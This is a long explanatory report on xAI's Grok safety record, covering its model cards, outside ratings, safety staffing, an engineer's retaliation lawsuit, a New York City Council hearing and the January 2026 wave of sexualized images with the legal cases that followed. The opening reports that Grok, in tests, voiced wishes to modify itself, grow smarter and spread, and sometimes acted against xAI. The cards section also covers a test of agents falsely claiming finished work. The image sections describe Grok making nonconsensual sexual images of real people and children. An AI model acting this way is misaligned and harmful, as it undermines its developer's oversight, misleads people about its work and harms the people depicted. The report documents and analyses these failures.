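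The card also reports that when testers asked Grok what it would do without duties or constraints, it expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence and spread. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers are weak evidence of how Grok would act. In tests that gave Grok a chance to work against xAI, it did so in 4 percent of cases, down from 12 percent for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

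xAI now also calls itself SpaceXAI, and it changed its cards considerably in July 2026. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company used a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, and it stopped treating the result as pass or fail. The new grading fixes a real flaw. But xAI did not publish an older model's score under the new grading, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent to 0.67 percent came from a more honest model.

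xAI's reporting on political bias is also hard to follow over time. On its own scale, where 0 means no bias and 1 means significant bias, Grok 4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast 0.79 with reasoning. xAI left bias out of the next two cards, reported a differently defined rate of 20.4 percent for Grok 4.5, and left it out again for Grok 4.6.

xAI changed its description of the Grok 4.5 tests within a week. The first edition of the model card stated that xAI had measured the model's knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons with safeguards on. The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* stated that xAI had run these tests without safeguards, but it reported the same scores. The later description is more plausible, because safeguards should lower such scores.

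SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the framework's safety thresholds. The framework then in force stated no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), about three times the expert average.

Most of the safety results for Grok 4.6 were good. It complied with 0.04 percent of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5, but its compliance rate on a public set of jailbreaks rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. It refused all the test's dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI designed many of these tests itself and has not released them, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

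The timing of xAI's model cards has remained uneven. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated July 8, six days before the date on the model's card. SB 53 requires a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so xAI may have missed that deadline unless it published the required information elsewhere. The Grok 4.6 card has the same date as that model's launch. Grok 4.7 followed in September 2026 and seems to have no public card.

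These delays matter more as Grok improves. In 2025 xAI could argue that some of its models were weaker than others already available, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark.

The cards cover text far better than images. Grok 4.20 could create images with a separate xAI tool, but its card reports no tests of that tool. The list of serious crimes in xAI's 2025 refusal tests included child sexual abuse material, but not sexual images of adults made without their consent.

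### How outsiders rate xAI

In December 2025, researchers scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, so xAI was not alone in having a weak framework. The study came out before the last two versions of xAI's framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. It collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and independent experts grade this evidence in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the summer 2026 edition, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The institute's campaigning for stricter regulation may influence its choice of questions, but it has no obvious grudge against Musk, who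 gave it $10 million in 2015.

A company's ranking can fall because it got worse or because others improved, so the failing grade is stronger evidence than the drop in rank. The grade still depends on how much weight the experts gave each area.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures something narrower, how much a company discloses about building and using its models. In the 2025 edition, xAI met 14 of 100 yes-or-no indicators, tying for last place with the image company Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives it a zero, for example, on how it tells users that it trains models on their data. The low total supports the complaint that outsiders have little to check, though it doesn't show that xAI's models are unsafe.

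### xAI's defense, and the limits of rating documents

xAI's documents include a case for its approach. It wants models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent without turning away people with sensitive but legitimate questions. In its own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of the harmful or borderline requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7 percent, and Grok refused none of the harmless ones. If those figures hold up outside xAI, Grok is better than a major rival at distinguishing attackers from ordinary users.

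In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI also reported a test of whether an agent falsely claims to have finished work. Grok scored 84 percent for honesty, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 59 percent. xAI left this test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and reported that the evaluators confirmed the company's findings about the model's hacking abilities. Outside testing is better than relying only on its own staff, but the evaluators' full findings would be more useful than the company's one-sentence summary.

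xAI is right that good tests for loss of control are hard to build, and every developer has this problem. It argued in the August and December 2025 frameworks that the public can scrutinize Grok on X and that its staff can respond quickly to what they see there. Public scrutiny did expose Grok's failures in 2025, but it is little use against someone who asks about a weapon in a private conversation.

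Some poor ratings may also reflect poor documentation. A small company might test carefully but write little about it. A larger one could hire people to write an excellent framework that its engineers ignore. Someone rating xAI on August 20, 2025, could have credited it for setting a numerical limit on dishonesty, but xAI exceeded that limit six days later.

Evidence of how xAI handles safety in practice would include dated test results, the names or roles of the people who approved each release, and examples of releases it changed or delayed. None of xAI's frameworks or model cards describes a release that the company held back because of a test result.

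## Who worked on safety at xAI, 2024 to 2026

xAI has not published the size of its safety staff. The available figures come from unnamed insiders and from an engineer who is suing the company. They suggest that only a handful of people at xAI worked on AI safety in 2025, while X, part of the same group from March of that year, had more than a thousand content moderators.

### The size of the safety team in 2025

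In February 2026, Siddiqui and colleagues reported in the *Washington Post* that xAI's AI safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The xAI figure came from two unnamed people, so readers cannot tell how closely either worked with the team. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

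Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, later gave the New York City Council a similar number. He said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5 percent) had worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

The two accounts support each other less than they seem to, because Kim could have been one of the *Post*'s sources. They may also refer to different groups. Kim was talking about people who trained Grok to behave safely, while the *Post* described a team responsible for preventing major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. At a company this small, though, the same people could have done both jobs.

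The team handled only some of Grok's risks. The *Post* reported that other important responsibilities belonged to a small group of senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behavior. It didn't define these areas, but at most AI companies product safety covers how people can abuse a feature, such as an image editor, and model behavior covers the manner and refusals a model learns in post-training.

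| Group | Work | Known size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety team, xAI | Severe misuse, such as cyberweapons | Two or three for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people, in Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Senior leaders, xAI | Product safety, AI safety and model behavior | A "small group", three of whom left | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Monitoring team, xAI | Bad answers that automated systems miss | Unknown | xAI's promise of May 2025 |
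| AI tutors, xAI | Labeling and rating Grok's outputs | Hundreds | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Content moderators, X | Posts that may break X's rules | 1,275 in April to September 2025 | X's report under EU law |

The tutors were by far the largest of the xAI groups whose size is known, and their ratings affected what Grok refused to do. But they followed managers' instructions, and nobody has reported that they could block a release.

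A team of two or three was too small to be the round-the-clock monitoring team xAI promised in May 2025. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick days. Either xAI assigned other employees to the monitoring or it did not fully keep the promise.

The same few people may also have done much of the work on the four model cards xAI issued between August 20 and November 17, 2025. That workload would help explain why Grok 4's card came six weeks late and why xAI had described an English-only test as multilingual. But xAI has not said who wrote the cards, and engineers on other teams may have run many of the tests.

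### Why X's staff did not know whom to warn

X's safety staff could see some of Grok's failures before anyone at xAI had to deal with them, because the @grok account posts on X. The staff also received users' complaints, but two people told the *Post* that they had trouble finding the right xAI team to contact.

If the @grok account began giving out private home addresses when users asked where someone lives, a moderator at X could remove each reply, but only xAI could stop Grok from writing more. xAI could add an instruction to the system prompt, build a filter for addresses, or retrain the model to refuse. Three different teams might handle those jobs, and the moderator would have no way of knowing which one was at fault.

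Companies usually solve this problem by having one person or team receive all such warnings and find the right engineer. Before the sale, Twitter had a route of this kind, in which a moderator could pass a hard case to specialists and then to the company's lawyers. The March 2025 merger put X and xAI under one parent but evidently did not create a clear route between their safety staffs.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Some warnings reached people with authority, and the *Post* reported that xAI ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. The lack of a contact at xAI for X's staff was therefore only part of the problem.

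### The departures of December 2025 and February 2026

In early December 2025, three of the senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced they were leaving. The *Post* did not give their reasons. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and by early January the company faced a global scandal over how people used them.

When the three resigned, xAI lost much of its experienced safety leadership just as it gave a risky image feature to everyone with an X account. So few people had worked under them that there were not many obvious successors. The timing does not show that they resigned over the feature, or that they would have stopped the launch if they had stayed.

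Two co-founders, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, left in February 2026, shortly after SpaceX bought xAI. The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff* (2026) described Ba as the company's research and safety lead. With their exits, six of the 12 founders had left, along with about half a dozen researchers. Those who had left earlier included Igor Babuschkin, who had publicly explained the unauthorized prompt change of February 2025.

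Ba and Wu both thanked Musk and their colleagues warmly, and neither mentioned safety. According to The Daily Beast's summary of a *Financial Times* report, staff were frustrated with leaders who promised Musk too much, and Musk was also frustrated and had been reviewing the company's leadership.

Former employees gave The Verge a harsher account that month. One described safety at xAI as a dead organization. Another said Musk was trying to make Grok more unhinged because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Musk attributed the departures to a reorganization, which he said was meant to help the company work faster and had required parting with some people.

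Musk's explanation fits the *Financial Times* report, and a company that had grown so quickly and just changed owners had reasons to reorganize. People who leave a company and talk to reporters are also more likely to be unhappy than those who stay. But even if the reorganization caused most of the exits, safety could still have been as weak as the former employees described. Musk could have rebutted them by naming the new heads of safety, or at least by saying how large their teams were.

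### Recruitment after January 2026

After the image scandal, xAI tried to recruit more people to its AI safety team. Siddiqui and colleagues found advertisements for several new safety jobs and for a manager who would handle requests from law enforcement. One of the technical jobs involved developing software "to detect and remediate violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety."

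That is close to what Twitter's trust and safety engineers did, and Twitter still had 55 of them after the cuts. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is different work. xAI needed both, since its model posts in public on a social network, but the job description suggests that xAI created at least some of the new positions in response to the latest scandal rather than the severe risks in the safety framework.

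The number of people xAI hired is unknown, because job advertisements do not show whether the jobs were filled and the latest public figures for the team's size are for 2025. The company's model cards from the summer of 2026 cover a wider range of tests than its first ones, including tests of hacking and of agents' honesty about their work, so someone was building and running them.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

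Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to an important leadership position within months. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported that he later led the company's research tooling, the software its researchers use to develop models. So he was not in a separate safety department, but he would have known how xAI trained Grok and who worked on it.

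Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned his superiors about Grok. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) lists the risks he raised as discrimination, misinformation and help with developing dangerous weapons.

Ba was Kim's supervisor. The suit alleges that Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing, but that Ba defied Musk's directives and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim insisted on. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

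If this is true, Ba, whom the press described as xAI's safety lead, was the main obstacle to safety work there. He is not a defendant, and the news reports on the suit do not include a response from him.

Kim's account of Musk conflicts with what the former employees told The Verge, but both could be partly right. Musk may have wanted xAI to test for weapons risks, which he had warned about for years, while objecting to limits on what Grok could say about politics or sex. Kim could easily have blamed Musk, and his choice not to makes this part of the suit somewhat more believable. But Kim's claim that he was carrying out Musk's wishes also helps his case, because it makes him look less like an employee who defied company policy.

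xAI's own documents make some of the alleged warnings look reasonable. Grok 4's high virology scores and the admission that earlier versions had been willing to help with serious crimes both date from August 2025, weeks before the dismissal. But xAI had also added its filters for weapons questions by then, so at least some safety measures were getting through while Kim worked there.

### What Kim has to prove

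The first claim in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, is for retaliation under section 1102.5(b) of California's Labor Code. That section protects employees who tell a superior about something they reasonably believe breaks the law, but it does not cover every warning that a product is dangerous. This is probably why Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts."

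xAI could answer that a prediction of future lawbreaking is not a report of a violation. The result may depend on whether Kim pointed to specific laws or specific conduct at the time, for example in an email.

He must then show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he does, California law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate reason. Firing someone shortly before he is to give a presentation criticizing the company's safety work is suspicious, but it could be a coincidence, particularly at a company with so much turnover. Messages between Kim and Ba, the draft presentation and any earlier complaints about Kim's work would be better evidence than the timing.

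Kim also claims wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages, so he has a financial interest in the case. He has a professional interest in the subject too, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, announced the week before he sued that he had become its president. No court has yet tested his account.

California's SB 53 strengthened protection for certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job.

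xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit in June 2026. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

### The New York City Council hearing

Kim repeated parts of his account before the New York City Council in October 2026. The council was investigating AI safety and wanted the large developers to testify under oath. On September 28 it subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit, ordering either Musk or another representative to appear. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to testify.

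The four companies appeared on October 5, but SpaceX did not. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called its absence a direct violation of the subpoena and said the council would go to court. SpaceX then agreed to send someone on October 16. Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to a CNBC report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026).

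Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs, represented SpaceX and testified by video. She was not responsible for testing models. Most of the other companies also sent policy staff, but Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

Kim also testified that he had raised concerns that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). He told the council that xAI had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to a report by the Spanish news agency EFE (Calibre800, *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS*, 2026).

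The alleged remark by his boss could have been a serious instruction or a bleak joke of the kind common among people who work on AI. Without the context or another witness, it is hard to know how much it meant. The number of safety staff is easier to check. SpaceX could have refuted it with its own figure for 2025, but press accounts of the hearing do not mention one.

Castillo Madrid testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterward that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, but she offered no proof. It would be surprising if a government affairs manager had missed a lawsuit that Reuters and Bloomberg had covered four months earlier, or if nobody had briefed her on it before a hearing where Kim was a witness. Someone at SpaceX certainly knew about Kim's dismissal and allegations, and the company chose a witness who could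 not or would not answer the question about them.

Menin also said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked how that was possible if Grok had strict controls. Castillo Madrid answered that her safety team could look into that specific instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026). Her answer confirms that a safety team existed in October 2026, but she addressed only the one image, and Menin was asking about the controls in general.

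A city council can do little about staffing at a company based in another state, so the council's main contribution was to get the parties' statements on the record. Menin has since introduced a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. The bill might encourage people like Kim to come forward, but it would pay nothing for warnings about dangers that are legal, and xAI could argue that much of what he reported was legal.

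### What the number of safety staff can show

Comparing two or three safety workers at xAI with dozens at OpenAI is unfair in one respect, because xAI was a much smaller company. A hypothetical laboratory with 40 safety workers among 2,000 technical employees would have 2 percent of its technical staff working on safety, not far above the 1.5 percent that follows from Kim's numbers.

For severe risks, though, the number of safety staff matters more than their share of the workforce. A model that can help with a biological weapon needs the same tests whether its developer has 200 engineers or 2,000. Those tests require someone who knows biology, and other tests require someone who knows hacking. Three people cannot be experts in every relevant subject, and if one resigns, the company may lose its only specialist in an area. xAI could partly make up for this by hiring outside testers, as it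 did with SecureBio.

Team labels also make safety headcounts less reliable. An engineer who builds a filter for chemical weapons questions is doing safety work even if the company counts that person under infrastructure. xAI may therefore have done more safety work than its reported headcount reflects, and the dozens of people counted at OpenAI may include researchers whose projects have little to do with its current products.

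A larger staff also doesn't help if its members have no authority. Kim's main complaint is that Ba rejected safety measures Kim had proposed. If he is right, ten more safety engineers reporting to Ba would have had their proposals rejected too. X's safety teams were much larger than xAI's, and management reportedly ignored them as well.

Even so, two or three people could not have tested each new model thoroughly, answered X's warnings and watched Grok's replies day and night. A very small headcount is therefore more informative than a large one, which doesn't show whether the team did good work.

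## Sexualized images made with Grok and the legal response, 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, people on X began asking the @grok account to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. xAI had spent much of the year relaxing its rules on sexual material, while X relied on software that recognizes known illegal images but misses new ones. Nearly a year later, regulators in Brussels and London were still working toward decisions, and American states had only begun to sue.

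### How xAI changed its rules on sexual material

In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would work with sexual and other disturbing content. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Human resources also told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

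xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer that advice had changed, according to two people. Someone who worked on the image generator said that labeling AI-made nudes had become acceptable. This person had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

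A filter that blocks nudity has to learn from labeled examples, so labeling nudes doesn't prove that a company wants to produce them. But xAI was also training Grok to take part in sexual conversations, which is harder to explain as a precaution. The 90 percent figure is one worker's impression, not a count, but X's users had noticed the same behavior. In June 2025, a post about Grok undressing women in real photos got more than 27 million views.

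Musk left his government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI's offices. Two people told the *Post* that he repeatedly championed a new measure of success in meetings, "user active seconds," which tracks how long people converse with Grok. This measure gives a company a reason to avoid refusals, because users may stay longer and request more images if the chatbot grants their requests.

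Weeks later xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The *Post* obtained and verified Ani's instructions from the source code of Grok's website. xAI had instructed the character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION," to be extremely jealous and to be sexually forward. Its instructions for other companions also stressed holding the user's attention. These documents support the accounts of unnamed employees and are stronger evidence of xAI's intentions.

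xAI's image tool, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy mode" that generated explicit content, and the company used it as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Musk later described the intended limit. With adult settings on, he said, Grok would allow American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans," much as an R-rated film does.

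Sexual images of fictional adults are legal in the United States, and X had long allowed adult material, so this policy was defensible on its own. But it depended on Grok distinguishing fictional adults from real people and children. Image editing makes that much harder because users usually start with a photograph of a real person.

### Image editing for every account on X

In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the *Post* that Grok was "completely unlike" other AI services for altering images. With most of them, a user has to upload a photo, edit it and then find somewhere to publish it. On X the photo was often already there, and the @grok account published the edit itself, where the person in the picture and her followers could see it.

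On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* article, took these counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The trend had started before Musk joined in, but the timing suggests that he helped it grow.

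The surge was good for business. On January 6, X's head of product wrote that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. The *Post* cited figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Grok app downloads were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. Musk celebrated Grok's rise in the app store rankings while criticism of the images was growing. The increased use gave xAI a reason to be slow about ending the episode, though it does not show that xAI planned it.

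### Why X's filters missed the images

X found child sexual abuse material mainly by hash matching, which can catch only copies of known images. Hash matching can often recognize a copy that has been cropped or resized, but replacing a person's clothes creates a new image with no match. The original would not have matched either, because it was an ordinary photograph.

Finding new material takes other tools, such as software that estimates whether a picture shows nudity or a child. Unlike moderators of ordinary posts, xAI received both the request to the @grok account and the finished picture before anyone else saw them, so it could have checked either one and stopped the post.

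A nudity detector on X would have solved only part of the problem, because X permits adult content and a picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

Human review was no substitute when Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. Dividing them among X's 1,275 moderators would have given each more than 380 to review every day on top of their other work. Moderators could remove images that users reported, but by then the person pictured had usually found the image or heard about it.

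Two unnamed people told the *Post* that X's safety teams had warned management about images of both children and celebrities, but the *Post* did not publish the messages. New Mexico has since alleged that employees, testers and users all gave repeated warnings, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images* (2026) noted that the state's announcement did not say when. The clearest dated warning is the widely read post of June 2025, which appeared on xAI's own platform six months before the company gave everyone the editing tool.

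### Two estimates of the number of images

The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that Musk's company had sued over its research on hate speech, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 (11 days) | December 31 to January 8 (9 days) |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, all from January 1 to 7 |
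| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualized | About 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | Just over 3 million | 1.8 million |
| Images appearing to show children | About 23,000 | No estimate |

The center counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It then scaled up from its sample. Its totals imply that Grok produced about 4.6 million images in the 11 days, so each sampled image represents about 230. The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales to a little over 23,000.

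The center publicized a rate of one such image about every 41 seconds, which is the 950,400 seconds in eleven days divided by 23,000. This is an average, and the images must have come much faster at busy times.

The estimate is scaled up from 101 images, so with sampling error the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The center's reviewers may also have misjudged ages, which are hard to tell even in real photographs, and this could have made the estimate too high or too low.

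The *Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues called their figure conservative.

The different periods explain little of the gap between the totals. Applying the center's 65 percent to the 4.4 million images the *Times* counted gives about 2.9 million, still more than a million above the *Times* figure. Most of the gap must come from which people each group counted and how revealing a picture had to be to qualify. The estimates agree on the scale, which matters more than the difference between them. California's attorney general cited another analysis, which found that more than half of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year's showed people in minimal clothing.

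Neither estimate shows how many images were made without consent. Some users took part willingly as a joke, and Musk's own bikini picture would count under the center's definition. The 23,000 images also may not all be illegal, since a picture of a child in swimwear could meet the center's definition but not a criminal one. Vergnolle (2026) presented the estimate as a minimum and the center's broad category as a legal one by writing, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, that Grok had made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

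Both totals include only the images Grok posted publicly on X, so in that respect they are too low. Nobody outside xAI knows how many images people made in the Grok app and on its website.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues pointed to Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 40 times as many sexualized images in just over a week, though the numbers aren't equivalent because videos took more effort to make.

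### The restrictions of January 2026

| Date | Restriction | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Only paying subscribers can create images with Grok on X | Subscribers could continue as before |
| Mid-January | Nobody can ask the @grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing | Get some other close-fitting clothing from the account, and sexual content from the app and website |
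| Mid-January | X and the Grok app block such images where they are illegal | Create them in the app in the United States |

The second row describes what Conger and colleagues found by January 22, and the third reflects the *Post*'s test after the announcement.

Limiting the feature to subscribers sharply reduced the number of images and gave X payment details that could help identify offenders. But critics objected that xAI was now selling the feature that had caused the harm, and Virginia later argued in court that the change "simply made that generation profitable."

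Blocking images only where they are illegal made protection depend on the user's location. If someone in a country where such images are legal edits a photo of a British woman, the block does not protect her, even though she still has not consented. This approach also left xAI to interpret the law in each place.

*UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters also tested Grok and found that it still generated sexualized images, even when users said the people in them had not consented. This is more serious than a gap in the filters because users had stated the lack of consent in the request itself. A simple test before release would have included such requests.

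### What Musk said about the images

On January 6 Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later that month he wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He also said Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state, and that if hacked prompts produced something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately."

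His denial and the center's estimate can both be true, because he spoke of naked children and the center also counted children in underwear and swimwear. But he said only that he did not know of any such images. California's attorney general wrote on January 16 that xAI had reportedly produced photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity.

The claim that Grok refuses anything illegal is harder to defend. In July 2026, xAI told a federal court that a user had generated child sexual abuse material with Grok. Musk could answer that he had allowed for occasional hacking, but most of the January episode involved plain requests that ordinary users typed in public, and xAI took more than a week to restrict them.

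Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and was the subject of sexualized images made with Grok, told the *Post* that he could have stopped the abuse on his own. She said he used to show her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based," slang for being unafraid to offend. She was in a custody dispute with him. Her account concerns Grok's manner more than its image tool, but it supports the view that he gave detailed instructions about the product.

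### Where the legal cases stood in December 2026

| Authority | Action | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Investigation of X, opened January 26 | No decision |
| Ofcom, Britain | Investigation of X, opened January 12 | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| California's attorney general | Demand letter to xAI, January 16 | No suit or settlement seems to have followed |
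| 35 attorneys general | Joint letter to xAI | Three of the offices have since sued |
| Baltimore | Suit, March 24 | No judgment seems to have followed |
| Virginia and Oregon | Separate suits, November 23 | Just filed |
| New Mexico | Suit, December 1 | No known answer from the defendants |

Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster than any of these authorities, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January. Governments can impose a ban without proving who knew what, but it also blocks everyone who used the chatbot for other purposes.

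### The European Commission and Ofcom

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must identify and reduce the serious risks its service creates. The European Commission is examining whether X did this when it deployed Grok. In announcing the case, the Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised," but it has not yet made a finding.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk and described X's controls as adequate. The sections on protecting minors mostly concerned their access to the platform, and controls on access do not protect a child who appears in someone else's picture.

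Vergnolle examined the three variants of Grok and concluded that X should have assessed each one, because each was either part of X's service or a related system. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the @grok account, which replies to users on X, and weaker for the standalone app. The Commission will have to decide which variants X should have assessed, and other platforms with built-in chatbots will be watching its decision.

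The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce nude images of real people, took effect at the start of December 2026, too late to apply to the January images. Vergnolle doubted that a new rule was more necessary than enforcing the old one.

The US government is putting pressure on the Commission. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to annul an earlier EU fine of €120 million. That fine did not concern Grok, but the request shows that any penalty over the images could lead to a dispute between governments.

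Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, acted before the Commission. It contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It is examining whether X assessed the risk of such images spreading and removed them quickly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, the duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025, so X had had nine months to comply before the images appeared. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

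Britain's Online Safety Act applies to images that the @grok account posts on X, because other users see them, but it leaves a large gap for images made and kept in the Grok app. The Act generally covers those only if they are pornographic, and then it requires age checks to keep children from viewing them. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

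Other British rules cover some of that gap. On February 3 the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, opened its own inquiry into X and xAI over their use of personal data, including whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. On February 6 it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created, so users can be prosecuted even if they never share the image.

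On October 14 Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and X's handling of reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom moved that issue from investigation to monitoring. The age-verification finding is one of the few official findings in the episode, but it does not address whether X let Grok spread illegal images. If Ofcom believes that X failed on the remaining issues, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

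### California and the 35 attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that Friday. He told the company to stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit images of people who had not consented and any sexual images of children. He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking. He called the material "potentially illegal," citing civil and criminal statutes. The letter was a demand that only a court could have enforced, though news reports sometimes treat it as an order.

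A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general made broader requests in a joint letter, described in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. They acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of sexualized images but wanted assurance that the limits would work and last. They also asked xAI to remove existing images and act against the users who had made them.

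Their most practical request was to let every X user stop Grok from editing their content. The person who posted a photo would decide, and software could apply the setting without judging what is sexual. It would not help people whose pictures were posted by someone else, including most children.

### The suits by Baltimore, Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico

All four governments rely on consumer protection law, which lets them argue that a company misdescribed its product or treated the public unfairly, without proving that each image was a crime.

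Baltimore sued in March, alleging that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant while it was spreading sexual images of people who had not consented. Stempel reported that the city called Musk's bikini picture a "public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits of real people. The city wants a court to order design changes and impose fines.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on November 23 against several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and xAI (by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence). Virginia's central allegation is that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The state argues that most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualized images of this kind and that xAI chose not to.

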